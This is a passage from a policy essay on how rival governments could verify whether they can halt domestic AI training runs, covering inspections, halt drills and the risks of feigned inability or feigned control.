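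A government that says "we cannot stop them" has already admitted weakness, and a rival that thinks it is lying may punish it anyway. Proof at least shows the rival that threatening the government is pointless, and the government could share it privately with the rival's negotiators. Proof is a good defense against sanctions but a poor one against sabotage, because a rival that gives up on the government has more reason to act against the labs directly. A government worried about sabotage should probably admit inspectors rather than publish an inventory.

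Secrecy is the second difficulty. CSET warns that transparency can conflict with security, and labs would reasonably fear that foreign inspectors might steal model weights or training methods. But much of the evidence of inability is in government offices. Inspectors could read officials' orders to the labs, court filings and licensing records without seeing any weights. These records could show that the government lacked legal authority or had made a serious effort to enforce a halt. They wouldn't rule out a secret training run, and Patell and Guest say the technology for checking AI systems without exposing their secrets is still at an early stage.

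A government might also pretend that it can halt its labs when it can't. Xi might find it humiliating to admit that the party can't control a private company, and a president might promise a halt before asking whether his lawyers could defend it. Either might hope that the other side would stop first. A rival that looked only for feigned inability would miss this and might pause its own labs without getting a halt in return.

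A government can prove that it is able to halt its labs more easily than it can prove that it is unable. Before a long halt, each government could stop all its known large training runs for a day while the other side's inspectors watched. A government that controlled its labs could do this fairly easily, and one that didn't would probably fail, however hard it tried. The drill would leave doubts, because labs might accept a one-day halt but sue over a six-month one, and any hidden run would continue. The two governments could limit the damage from any failure by halting for a week at a time and renewing only if both had complied.

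They could also make it safer to admit partial inability. Beijing might truthfully say that it could stop its ten main labs but couldn't promise to find every training run hidden by a city government. If Washington treated that admission as proof of bad faith, as Western governments treated Iraq's disclosures in 1995, Beijing would have good reason to promise a complete halt next time, whether or not it could deliver one.
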